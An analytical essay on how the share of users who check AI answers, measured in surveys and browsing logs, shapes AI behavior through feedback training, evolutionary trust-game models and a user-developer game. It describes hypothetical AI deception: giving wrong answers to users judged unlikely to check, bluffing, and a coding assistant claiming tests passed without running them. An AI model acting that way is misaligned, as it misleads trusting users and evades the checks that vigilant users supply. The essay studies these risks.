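# How a mix of vigilant and trusting users shapes the behavior of AI systems

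## Who checks AI answers, and why the mix matters

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT differ in how closely they check the answers. Some look up a claim or open its source before acting on it, while others accept the answer without checking. This difference matters to anyone who gets a wrong answer, and it may also affect everyone else who uses the same system, because developers adjust their systems according to how people react, and people can only react to what they notice.

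Suppose two people, Ruth and Tomas, ask an assistant which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The assistant answers that Asian elephants were, and links to an article. Ruth reads the answer and moves on. Tomas opens the article, sees that the elephant study dates from 2006, searches further and finds that bottlenose dolphins had passed the test in 2001. He gives the answer a thumbs-down. The question and the wrong answer come from an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), described in *The Decision to Verify*, which used them because chatbots tend to get this question wrong. The link would probably work, since *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts invented citations at only 1 to 2 percent. The page exists and describes a real study, so only someone who reads it with the question in mind will see that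 it doesn't establish which animal was first.

### Vigilant users, trusting users and how a system treats them

Tomas is a *vigilant user*, one who checks an AI system's outputs often enough to catch and penalize bad ones. Ruth is a *trusting user*, who rarely or never checks. Trust here means reduced checking, whatever the person feels. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between how much they trusted chatbot answers and how regularly they double-checked them (r = 0.01, 95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open outside pages. Pyae measured trust and checking with a single survey question each, while Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened, so the link between feeling trust and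 checking less is probably real. Still, it is loose enough that sorting people by their feelings would put many of them in the wrong group.

The *monitoring cost* of a check is the time, effort or money it takes. Tomas spent a few minutes on his. A 23-year-old interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that in a rush she would probably skip the sources, because reading them meant "extra work". Yazan and colleagues cite a count in which 88 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Nobody checks all of those claims, so a vigilant user is defined as someone who checks "often enough", not "always". The monitoring cost also varies with the task. Checking a date takes one search, but checking a long legal argument may take longer than writing it.

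A *uniform system* gives every user the same honesty, accuracy and effort. *Conditional treatment* means giving some users less of any of these because of what the system infers about them. Differences in tone or reading level do not count. An assistant may explain the mirror test to a ten-year-old with a story and to a zoologist with a reference to the original paper, as long as both learn that dolphins passed it before elephants did. Telling the child that elephants passed first, because children seldom look things up, is conditional treatment. A coding assistant also treats users conditionally if it runs the tests only for customers it expects to rerun them, and tells the others that the tests passed without running them. Simplified answers can be harder to classify. If a short, friendly answer about a drug leaves out a serious side effect, the difference is one of accuracy, because the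 omission changes what the reader will do.

### How a user's reaction reaches the system

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers add a stage of training on ratings. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is close to 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near-certainty. Further training then gradually shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. A developer can also train on signals from its own users, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, which is called *user-feedback training*.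 Either way, the scores reflect what raters liked, and raters who do not check answers cannot mark them down for errors they did not notice.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters who do not check answers prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one 70 percent of the time, and that raters who check never do. If a share v of the raters check, the wrong answer wins 0.7 × (1 − v) of the comparisons. If one rater in ten checks, the wrong answer wins 63 percent of them and gets the higher score. Once v passes two sevenths, or about 29 percent, it wins less than half and the right answer scores higher. If all users get the same answer, a minority of careful raters can therefore change it for everyone.

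Selection works more slowly and on a larger scale. Biologists use the word when organisms vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. AI has rough equivalents for each part. Models and products vary in behavior, with some admitting doubt where others bluff. Training strengthens some behaviors and weakens others, developers choose which version to release and build on, customers stay or leave, and rivals copy what sells. Behaviors that survive this process become more common even if nobody wanted them. Unlike natural selection, a developer can look ahead and remove a profitable behavior on purpose. But the analogy holds well for *frequency-dependent selection*, in which how well a type does depends on how common it and the other types are. Bluffing succeeds among users who rarely check and fails among those who often do, while checking brings little benefit where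 few systems bluff. Game theorists study this loop with a model called the trust game.

Ruth benefits from Tomas's checking, through ratings and selection, only if the system treats them alike. A system that responded to *cues*, meaning anything in a conversation, account or profile that hints how closely the user will check, could give Tomas the correct answer, dolphins, and keep giving Ruth the wrong one, elephants. Nobody would give the wrong answer a thumbs-down, because Tomas, the only one able to spot the error, would never see it. How well models can infer who checks is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how many people check at all.

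### What people say about their own checking

Estimates of how many users check AI answers range from almost everyone to almost no one. At the high end, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online in the winter of 2024–25 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. They recruited participants, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland, through their university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail. Of those who used chatbots, 38 percent said they always verify the output, 51 percent said they do so selectively and 11 percent said they never do. Some who "always" verify also said they accept a chatbot's summaries uncritically. The survey showed participants an example of a fabricated answer, which visibly shook a few of them and may have made caution seem like the right response.

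Warren and colleagues had a better sample of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least monthly. The polling firm YouGov selected them in May 2025 to match the population by gender, age, race and education. Almost 95 percent reported verifying some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The drop from 38 percent to 1.4 percent is probably due largely to wording. Warren and colleagues asked how often respondents took each of seven named steps, such as looking for more information online or reviewing the chatbot's sources, and it is harder to claim "always" for a list of specific tasks than for a good habit in general. In Pyae's survey, 67 percent agreed with a general statement about double-checking chatbot information before acting on it. His respondents came from technology-oriented online communities and were mostly students, many of them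 in computing or engineering, so they are likely to be more alert to errors than most people.

These findings seem to conflict with a figure that Ryser and colleagues quote from a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a person who checks some answers but not others can truthfully be counted in both the 95 percent and the 66 percent. Researchers can learn very little about how many answers people leave unchecked by asking whether they ever check.

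Rates are lower in surveys that ask specifically about clicking on sources. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Among those who had seen AI-generated answers in their search results, 33 percent said they always or often click through to the sources, 37 percent sometimes, and 28 percent rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey in Britain in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links, though the survey was part of a study by a publishers' association with a stake in the result.

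Such percentages depend on who is counted. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cited a 2026 survey of news audiences in which 42 percent of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reported 4 percent from the same survey. The two figures agree because the smaller one counts all respondents in 27 markets, of whom about one in ten use a chatbot for news in a given week. Only 44 percent of the chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts.

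### What people do

Observed behavior is much less diligent. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let software record the pages they visited. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, and about 18 percent of these brought up an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of their visits to such pages.

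The 1 percent figure may be too low, because the researchers matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary. It may also be too high, because, as Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains, a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted as a click on the summary. Users can also check a summary by opening an ordinary result. People opened one in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent on pages without a summary. Some ran another search. Many must have wanted a quick fact and seen no reason to doubt it. Still, around nine visits in ten did not lead directly to any page that could have confirmed or corrected the summary.

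The Reuters Institute's 33 percent is a share of people, and the 1 percent from Chapekis and colleagues is a share of visits, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. A lenient reading of "often" is one visit in five. If that is right, nobody outside that third ever clicks, and everyone searches equally often, people would click on a source in roughly 7 percent of visits, compared with 1 percent in the logs. Differences between countries, and between heavy and light searchers, could explain part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to people overestimating how often they click, a possibility the Reuters Institute also raises.

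Few people check the sources, even when explicitly asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots and evaluate the answers. They recorded the students' cursors and did not mention the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most interest, with a click rate of about 12 percent, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to support a precise rate, but the result is consistent with the larger logs.

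Yazan and colleagues found far more checking, under conditions that favored it. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that suggested the right answer for three and a wrong one for the other three. Each page had a web search button, correct answers earned a small bonus, and participants had installed a browser extension that they knew was tracking them. Many others quit the survey at the installation step, so the sample may be unusual. Of the 199 people, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, 54 did so for some, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1 percent of the outside pages people visited, so click counts like those of Chapekis and colleagues miss some real checking.

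Opening outside pages did not make people measurably better at rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers. This is partly because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that often come up in web searches, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. Many participants treated one agreeing source as enough. The same problem arises outside the laboratory wherever a chatbot and the first page of search results share a popular error. A user who checks and comes away reassured gives the developer the same signal as a user who never checked. The share of people who look things up is therefore an upper limit on the share who are vigilant enough to catch errors.

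### A trait of the person or of the task

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked answers by opening outside pages varied enormously between participants but hardly at all between questions. Chapekis and colleagues found something similar in ordinary Google use. In their statistical model, a person whose tendency to click is one standard deviation above average has about five times the average person's odds of clicking on a search result.

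Decision-making habits account for a little of this. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 810 volunteers sorted ten statements about nutrition into facts and myths between August 2023 and April 2024. They could decide alone, or ask to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. A questionnaire measured their "vigilance", the habit of gathering information thoroughly before deciding, and their "buckpassing", the habit of leaving decisions to others, each on a scale from 0 to 12. Participants who opened an explanation spent about 14 seconds reading it on average. Each extra point of vigilance was associated with half a second more reading, and each extra point of buckpassing with 0.4 seconds less. Strong buckpassers asked for the verdict on 33 percent of statements and weak ones on 25 percent. These effects are small, and people who spend longer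 reading an explanation are not necessarily checking it. Where ChatGPT was wrong, participants classified 23 percent of statements correctly if they had looked at its verdict and 57 percent if they had not, though some of that gap must arise because people ask for help when they are already unsure.

The same person, however, may check AI answers more carefully for some tasks than for others. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues would never trust ChatGPT on an important question outside their own knowledge, yet relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Among Pyae's respondents, 68 percent said they always verify facts, 52 percent numbers and 37 percent creative ideas. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern using conversations rather than recollections. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, used automated classifiers on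 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning than in other conversations. The company could not see checks made outside the chat, such as running a program to test it. If the pattern holds, though, people scrutinize polished work less, even when it is the kind of work where errors often do the most harm.

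The findings on persons and on tasks are compatible. Yazan and colleagues asked six low-stakes trivia questions in one sitting, so they had little chance to see people adapt to the stakes. A person seems to have a fairly steady checking habit within one kind of task, but different habits for different kinds. "Vigilant" and "trusting" therefore best describe a person doing a particular task. Tomas, for example, may check every claim about animals but accept every spreadsheet formula. Theories that divide the public into two fixed types are simplifications, but acceptable for many purposes. Because habits vary by task, a system could find cues in the request itself about whether the user will check the answer, without knowing anything about who sent it.

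The surveys and logs don't measure whether users penalize bad answers, which is the other half of vigilance. Warren and colleagues listed seven ways to verify an answer in their questionnaire, but no way to report a bad one. The closest evidence is Pyae's finding that 74 percent of respondents felt comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong, but people who feel comfortable complaining may not make a complaint that a developer will use. If Tomas helped Ruth, he did so by pressing a button after he found the mistake. Had he just noted the right answer and closed the window, the next person to ask would have got "elephants" again. So the number of people who check matters, but so does whether their objections reach the developer, and whether the resulting system gives the same answer to people who would never have objected.

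## Why checking and trusting coexist: evolutionary models of trust

A user like Ruth saves time by not checking answers, and she still benefits from any improvement in accuracy that other people's complaints bring about. Others therefore have reason to copy her, until too few checkers remain to catch errors. Once bad answers become common, checking is worth the time again. Researchers can use evolutionary models of trust to work out where this process leads. Everyone might settle on the same habit, several habits might persist side by side, or the mix of habits might keep cycling.

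### How being rare can be an advantage

These models rest on frequency-dependent selection, which a field experiment with fake salamanders shows in a simple form. In *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009) set out 50 clay salamanders a day at the edge of a wood in Tennessee, each with half a peanut glued to its underside. Some had a stripe along the back and the others were plain. For six days, 45 of the 50 were plain. On the seventh day, they tested the birds with 25 of each, and the birds attacked 16 plain salamanders but only 6 striped ones. Then 45 of the 50 were striped for six days, and on the next test day the birds attacked 19 striped salamanders and 11 plain ones. The birds tended to attack whichever pattern had recently been common, so the pattern that had been rare survived better.

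If each of two types does better than the other while it is rare, neither can take over completely. The result is a *polymorphism*, the lasting coexistence of two or more types in one population. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes several ways this can happen, one of which, deceptive mimicry, resembles the problem of trust. In a classic experiment it cites, an experimenter offered starlings mealworms, some made bitter with quinine. Nearly all the edible mealworms that looked like the bitter ones survived while they were rare, but a smaller share survived as they became more common. An unreliable partner in a mostly reliable population similarly benefits from an expectation that others have created, and that expectation weakens as unreliable partners become more common.

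### A trust game with the option to check

McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008) applied this reasoning to cooperation in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*. They asked why individuals differ so persistently in how trusting and trustworthy they are, when we might expect selection to push everyone toward the same best behavior.

The starting point is a game with two stages. A first player decides whether to trust a partner. If the first player refuses, both get a payoff of s. Otherwise the partner either cooperates, which gives both of them r, or defects, which gives the partner 1 and the first player 0. The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < r < 1, so both prefer cooperation to having no dealings, but the partner gains most by defecting. If the two know nothing about each other, a trusted partner does best to defect, so the first player does best to refuse. Both then get s, although cooperation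 would have given them r. In the case of AI, the first player might be a person with a question and the partner a chatbot. Then s is what each side gets if the person does without the chatbot, r is what each gets from a good answer, and 1 is what the developer gains when a bad answer that is cheap to produce or flatters the user goes unnoticed.

In McNamara and colleagues' model, each partner cooperates with its own probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. First players also differ. Accepters always trust and rejecters never do. Samplers give up c of their payoff to look at n of the partner's past decisions, and trust the partner if at least k of those were cooperative. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their behavior apart from occasional mutations.

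The probability that a sampler accepts a partner of reliability p is

a(k, p) = Σ [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x), summed from x = k to x = n.

This is the chance of seeing at least k good acts in n observations. For accepters a is 1, and for rejecters it is 0. A first player's average payoff is

w₁(k) = Σ f₂(p) × {[1 − a(k, p)] × s + a(k, p) × p × r} − c,

where f₂(p) is the share of partners with reliability p and the sum runs over all values of p. Only samplers pay c. A partner's average payoff is

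w₂(p) = Σ f₁(k) × {[1 − a(k, p)] × s + a(k, p) × [p × r + (1 − p)]},

where f₁(k) is the share of first players of each type. The final square bracket contains the temptation, since a trusted partner earns r when it cooperates and 1 when it defects.

### When checking pays

Suppose s = 0.3, r = 0.7 and c = 0.02, and samplers check two past acts and require both to be good (n = k = 2). Half of the partners never cooperate (p = 0), and the other half cooperate 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8). Samplers always reject partners who never cooperate, and get 0.3. A reliable partner passes the test with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so samplers who meet one get an average of 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.466. Samplers' overall average is the mean of 0.3 and 0.466, minus the 0.02 deducted for sampling, which is 0.363. Accepters average 0.56 with reliable partners and get nothing from the others, so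 their overall average is 0.28.

| Share of partners with p = 0.8 (the rest have p = 0) | Accept | Sample | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.363 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.56 | 0.446 | 0.30 |

Checking partners by sampling their behavior is the best choice only when partners vary in reliability. With these payoffs, sampling is best when between 12 and 71 percent of partners are reliable. Below that range rejecting is best, and above it accepting is best. When all partners are reliable, a sampler's payoff is 0.114 lower than an accepter's. Only 0.02 of that gap is deducted for sampling, and the rest comes from rejecting good partners who happened to slip once in two observations. People who drop a useful assistant after one bad answer lose out in the same way.

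### Why partners split into two kinds

The partners' payoffs depend on how many first players sample. Rejecters give every partner the same s, so they don't affect which partners do better. Against accepters, an unreliable partner (p = 0) earns 1 and a reliable one (p = 0.8) earns 0.76. Against samplers, the unreliable partner earns 0.3 and the reliable one 0.594. The unreliable partner does better overall once accepters make up more than about 55 percent of the remaining first players.

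Partners of intermediate reliability earn the least. At the 55 percent mark, partners with p = 0 and p = 0.8 both earn 0.686, but a partner with p = 0.4 earns 0.661 because it passes the samplers' test only 16 percent of the time and gives up many chances to exploit accepters. Selection therefore favors partners that are either completely unreliable or reliable enough to satisfy samplers, a pattern biologists call disruptive selection.

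Variation among first players now maintains variation among their partners, and vice versa. Unreliable partners persist because they benefit from accepters. Their presence keeps sampling worthwhile, and samplers in turn reward reliable partners. When enough partners are reliable, accepting without checking remains sensible. In this simplified example, with only two kinds of partner and no rejecters, the population is in balance when 55 percent of first players accept, 45 percent sample and 71 percent of partners are reliable. Accepters and samplers then both earn 0.398, so trusting users do as well as vigilant ones.

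If the cost of sampling falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the share of reliable partners at the balance point rises from 71 to 74 percent. Surprisingly, the share of samplers does not change, because it depends only on the partners' payoffs. Samplers and accepters both benefit from the increase in reliability, but the gain is limited because people would stop sampling if reliability rose any further.

### What the simulations produced

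McNamara and colleagues tracked the full range of reliability in steps of 0.01. The results depended heavily on n, the number of past acts a sampler could observe.

With n = 0, checking is impossible and trust collapses. Reliability doesn't affect a partner's payoff against rejecters, so it could drift upward if mutation didn't keep producing a few accepters. Against accepters, any increase in reliability lowers the partner's payoff, so the most common value of p was always zero. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) reports a similar failure when players interact on networks. Trust never evolved in well-mixed populations, on lattices or on random networks, though trustworthiness sometimes did. Trust emerged only on networks where a few players have very many contacts, and only under one rule for comparing payoffs. Network structure therefore rarely made up for a lack of information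 about partners.

With n = 1, partners formed a single cluster. When mutation in reliability was low or moderate, partners varied too little for sampling to be worthwhile, and the cluster stayed at zero reliability. High mutation created enough variation to make sampling worthwhile, and the cluster moved to a higher reliability.

With n = 2 or more, two clusters of partners could coexist, one completely unreliable and the other fairly reliable. In one stable case, with s = 0.56, r = 0.77 and c = 0.04, they coexisted with a mixture of accepters, rejecters and samplers, most of whom insisted on two good acts out of two. The effect of the second observation follows from the formula for a(k, p). A sampler who sees one act accepts with probability p, so a small improvement raises acceptance by the same amount however reliable the partner already is. A sampler who demands two good acts accepts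 with probability p², so improving from 0 to 0.1 raises acceptance by only one percentage point, while improving from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by 17. Unreliable partners therefore gain almost nothing from these samplers by improving slightly, which keeps the two clusters apart.

McNamara and colleagues tested how general the pattern was by drawing 100,000 random sets of payoffs, costs and mutation rates for each n from 2 to 4. Two clusters or unstable dynamics became more common as n rose. More chances to observe partners therefore led to more variety, whereas one might expect less if checking simply removed untrustworthy partners.

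Mutation creates the first differences between partners, without which nobody would have a reason to sample. It could also have produced the samplers directly, which would have made the result trivial. To prevent this, McNamara and colleagues made mutations to sampling rarer than mutations between accepting and rejecting. Samplers then remained common only where sampling was advantageous. In *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, McNamara and Leimar argue more broadly that differences between individuals can fundamentally change a game, although theorists often leave them out as harmless noise.

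### Cycles, and what steadies them

Some of the simulations never settled. When reliable partners were common, accepters spread, which favored less reliable partners. As reliability fell, rejecters took over. Selection then favored more reliable partners, average reliability recovered, and the cycle began again. Such a population can look polymorphic at any moment even though the shares of its types keep changing.

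We should expect cycles when two populations adapt to each other. Theorists often describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) explains that when several populations evolve this way in response to one another, a state in which every type remains present can never attract the populations from nearby. The populations in the simplified example above would forever circle their balance point of 55 percent accepters and 71 percent reliable partners.

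They then add a simple form of mutation:

rate of change = x × (f − f̄) + M × (m − x).

Here x is a type's share, f its payoff, f̄ the average payoff in its population, M the mutation rate and m the share the type would reach under mutation alone. The second term pulls each type's share back from extremes. In the simplified example, even a small M turns the endless loop into a spiral toward a point near the balance without mutation, though Bauer and colleagues show that mutation doesn't stabilize every game.

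Reputations can keep a mix of checking and trusting stable even without mutation. *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2012) modeled online marketplaces such as eBay, where a buyer and a seller seldom meet twice. Buyers could buy from anyone, buy from nobody, or choose sellers by reputation, and sellers could ship the goods or cheat. Buyers who bought from anyone coexisted stably with buyers who checked reputations, and most sellers were honest. When cheating brought a seller little extra profit, a small fraction of buyers who checked reputations was enough to protect all the others. But a market with no buyers and no honest sellers was also stable, so whether trust developed could depend on where the market started.

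Someone also has to supply the ratings, as Tomas did, unpaid, with his thumbs-down. In Masuda and Nakamura's model, honest trade disappears if too few buyers rate sellers by their conduct. The minimum share was 60 percent in one of their examples and 3.8 percent in another. They held this share fixed and assumed that buyers lost nothing by rating, but they acknowledge that real buyers may prefer to leave the work to others.

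Plentiful information can remove the variety. *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) models investors who sometimes know, without paying for it, what share of the proceeds a trustee will return. *The Evolution of Trust* (Prosocial World, 2013), by one of the three, explains that if investors know this often enough, everyone ends up trusting and trustworthy, while an intermediate amount of knowledge produces endless cycles of trust and distrust. The team also reports support from large online experiments. Reliable and unreliable partners therefore seem to coexist lastingly only when information is available but costly or patchy, as it mostly is for AI users.

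### Some people, or everyone some of the time

If 45 percent of first players sample, it may be the same 45 percent every time, or each player may sample 45 percent of the time. The payoffs are the same either way. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube, 2025) discusses this ambiguity using birds that choose between a steady food source and a changeable one. A bird can go to the same source every day, or spend a little effort to find out how much food the changeable source holds. Suppose the changeable source has half as much food as the steady one on bad days and twice as much on good days. With very many birds, and when checking takes almost no effort, a third always visit the steady source, a third always visit the changeable one and only a third check first.

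The uninformed birds survive for a different reason than accepters do in the trust game. Informed birds lose their advantage by crowding into the better place, whereas samplers change which partners do well. In both cases, looking first becomes less valuable as more individuals do it. Since all types earn the same at the balance point, tiny differences between individuals can decide who becomes which type. Among AI users, a slightly faster way to look things up or a bit more knowledge of the subject might be enough. This account fits the steady personal habits that Yazan and colleagues observed in their trivia experiment, and it fits people's tendency to check some kinds of task more than others.

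### How much carries over to AI

A partner in the trust game has the same p for everyone. It can't see who samples, so it can't be reliable with samplers and careless with accepters, and p varies only between partners. The closest parallel in AI is a market of uniform systems, some dependable for everyone and others for no one. Ruth does fairly well in such a market because she often chooses a system that people like Tomas have helped to keep in business. A partner that adjusted to each person would break the link between Tomas's choices and Ruth's results.

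The model also assumes an infinite number of partners, but a handful of companies supply the leading AI models. A single company's decision can change the reliability that hundreds of millions of people experience, so the share of reliable systems can't adjust smoothly. The many small products built on those models look more like the partners in the theory.

Retraining a model on user ratings only loosely resembles inheritance. In the simulations, individual partners never improve; the offspring of more successful partners replace them, and each offspring's reliability differs from its parent's by at most one hundredth. A developer who retrains a model changes the same product, sometimes drastically and in many respects at once. However, Bauer and colleagues point out that the replicator equation also describes a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats actions that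 were rewarded, and that a more sophisticated method, Q-learning, adds a term resembling mutation. The same pressures can therefore act on a system that learns from rewards and never reproduces.

The time needed to reach a stable balance is a bigger obstacle. McNamara and colleagues let some simulations run for 10 million generations before giving up on a stable result, and AI systems will not go through that many versions under constant conditions. The direction in which a given mix of users pushes AI behavior is therefore a more useful guide than the eventual balance.

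People also choose when to check less shrewdly than the samplers that selection produces. In the experiments reported in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, participants often decided whether to trust someone without finding out how much that person stood to gain by cheating. They understood that temptation makes betrayal more likely, but underestimated how much. People may also check less as a relationship goes on. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) treats trust as no longer checking a partner who has cooperated often enough. Many people probably get used to an assistant this way, which works as long as the assistant stays the same, but an update can change p after they have stopped checking.

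Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) reviewed the theory in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* and listed direct tests of several related models, but none of the trust game of McNamara and colleagues. They also described later theoretical work that extended the basic argument to other games, including contests over resources. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of payoffs, but there is little evidence that it explains the variety among real people or animals.

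The most important mismatch is that a sampler studies a partner's past, while Tomas looked up the answer he had just received. Suppose that a user checks every answer, catches every bad one and then does without it. This user's payoff is p × r + (1 − p) × s − c, compared with p × r for an accepter. Checking is worthwhile whenever (1 − p) × s is greater than c, even if all systems are identical, because each system still makes occasional errors. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.02, that holds as long as reliability is below about 93 percent.

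On the other side, the system earns r for a good answer, 1 for a bad answer that slips through and s for a bad answer that the user catches. If a share v of users check, good answers pay better when

v > (1 − r) / (1 − s).

With r = 0.7 and s = 0.3, at least 43 percent of users would have to check. If r were 0.95, so that a bad answer gained the system very little, 7 percent would be enough. The system's payoff now changes linearly with p, so intermediate reliability is no longer the worst choice. Vigilant and trusting users still coexist in this version of the model, but nothing drives systems into two separate groups.

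Real checks also miss errors, as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. If checkers catch only half of the bad answers, the required shares double, to 86 and 14 percent. Chapekis and colleagues counted how often users clicked on the sources of AI summaries, and the rate was 1 percent. If checks were that rare, then even with perfect checks, good answers would benefit the system more than bad ones only if r were above 0.993, which means the system would have almost nothing to gain from a bad answer.

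## How users' checking and developers' safety choices drive each other

The last calculation assumed that a user who catches a bad answer discards it but keeps using the product. Many people would stop using the product instead, and the developer would lose whatever they might have brought in later, so each vigilant user would have more influence. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this situation. Users decide how closely to check, developers decide whether to make their systems safe, and each side adapts to the other.

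### Five kinds of user and two kinds of developer

The model pairs users with developers at random for r rounds. (Here r is a number of rounds and v is a penalty, unlike in the trust game.) A developer earns b_c in every round in which the user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs c per round, whether or not anyone uses it. An unsafe developer avoids that cost but pays v, which could be a fine, in each round in which its system is used. Users gain b_u from a safe system and μ × b_u from an unsafe one, so a negative μ means unsafe systems harm them. Each check costs the user ε and always reveals whether the system is safe.

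Trusting users adopt the AI system in every round without checking whether it is safe, while some people never adopt it. Constant checkers check every round and stop using a system once they find it unsafe, a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. Relaxing checkers begin the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row they check only a quarter of the time. Withdrawing checkers instead cut back after three unsafe rounds in a row. They stay away from the system and check only a quarter of the time to see if the developer has improved.

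In their main simulations, Bashir and colleagues set b_u and b_c to 4, c to 0.5, v to 0.1, r to 10 and μ to −0.2. These values give the following average payoffs per round.

| User's strategy | User with safe developer | User with unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
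| Relaxing checker | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Withdrawing checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns only 0.39 from a checker because the checker leaves after the first of the ten rounds. (The calculations below start from these payoffs. A separate list of conditions in the paper, which compares strategies in pairs, has some inequality signs the wrong way round.)

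### How many checkers keep developers safe

Suppose that everyone adopts and a share x of users never check. Unsafe development pays better when

3.9x + 0.39(1 − x) > 3.5,

which means when x is above about 88.6 percent. This threshold is a calculation from the payoffs of Bashir and colleagues, who do not report it as a finding. Put the other way round, developers do better by being safe as long as at least 11.4 percent of users check. For other values, the smallest sufficient share of checkers is

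(c − v) / [(b_c − v) × (1 − 1/r)].

The numerator is what a developer saves by being unsafe, and the denominator is what it loses when a user checks and leaves. The share of users who have to check is as low as 11.4 percent only because safety costs little compared with the revenue from a user who stays. If safety cost 2 instead of 0.5, 54 percent would have to check. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the share to 6 percent, and if the penalty (v) is greater than the cost of safety (c), developers prefer to be safe even when nobody checks.

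In the earlier example of a user who rejects single answers, at least 43 percent of users had to check. Fewer need to check here, mainly because a developer who is caught loses nine rounds of business.

Repeated use also makes up for imperfect checks. If a constant checker recognizes an unsafe system only half the time, they stay for two rounds on average instead of one, and the required share of checkers rises only from 11.4 to 12.8 percent. If each check succeeds a tenth of the time, the share is 29 percent. Over a thousand rounds, someone who checks one round in a hundred and always recognizes an unsafe system leaves after about 100 rounds on average, a tenth of the way through. Such a user affects the developer about as much as a constant checker does over ten rounds. So even with the very low click rates that Chapekis and colleagues recorded, users might still discipline developers somewhat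 if they use a product for years and a click reliably exposes a bad one, though neither condition is certain. In this model, an unsafe system is also unsafe in every round, while a real assistant may mislead people only occasionally, which is harder to catch.

### When checking is worth the trouble

As in the trust game, checking is users' best strategy only when the share of safe developers is neither very high nor very low. The payoff table shows how quickly that range shrinks as checking becomes more burdensome.

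| Monitoring cost (ε) | Share of safe developers at which some form of checking is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 to 93 percent |
| 0.5 | 8 to 49 percent |
| 1 | 16 to 20 percent |

When the monitoring cost is above about 1.07, checking is never users' best choice, whatever share of developers are safe. That threshold is only about a quarter of the benefit of a safe system.

### Three stable outcomes

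Bashir and colleagues used the replicator equation to find the states to which users and developers return after a small disturbance. They name three such regimes:

- Nobody adopts and all developers are unsafe. This is stable whenever unsafe systems harm their users (μ < 0).
- Everyone adopts unsafe systems without checking. This is stable if unsafe systems are still better than nothing (μ > 0) and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
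- Everyone adopts safe systems without checking. This is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety (v > c).

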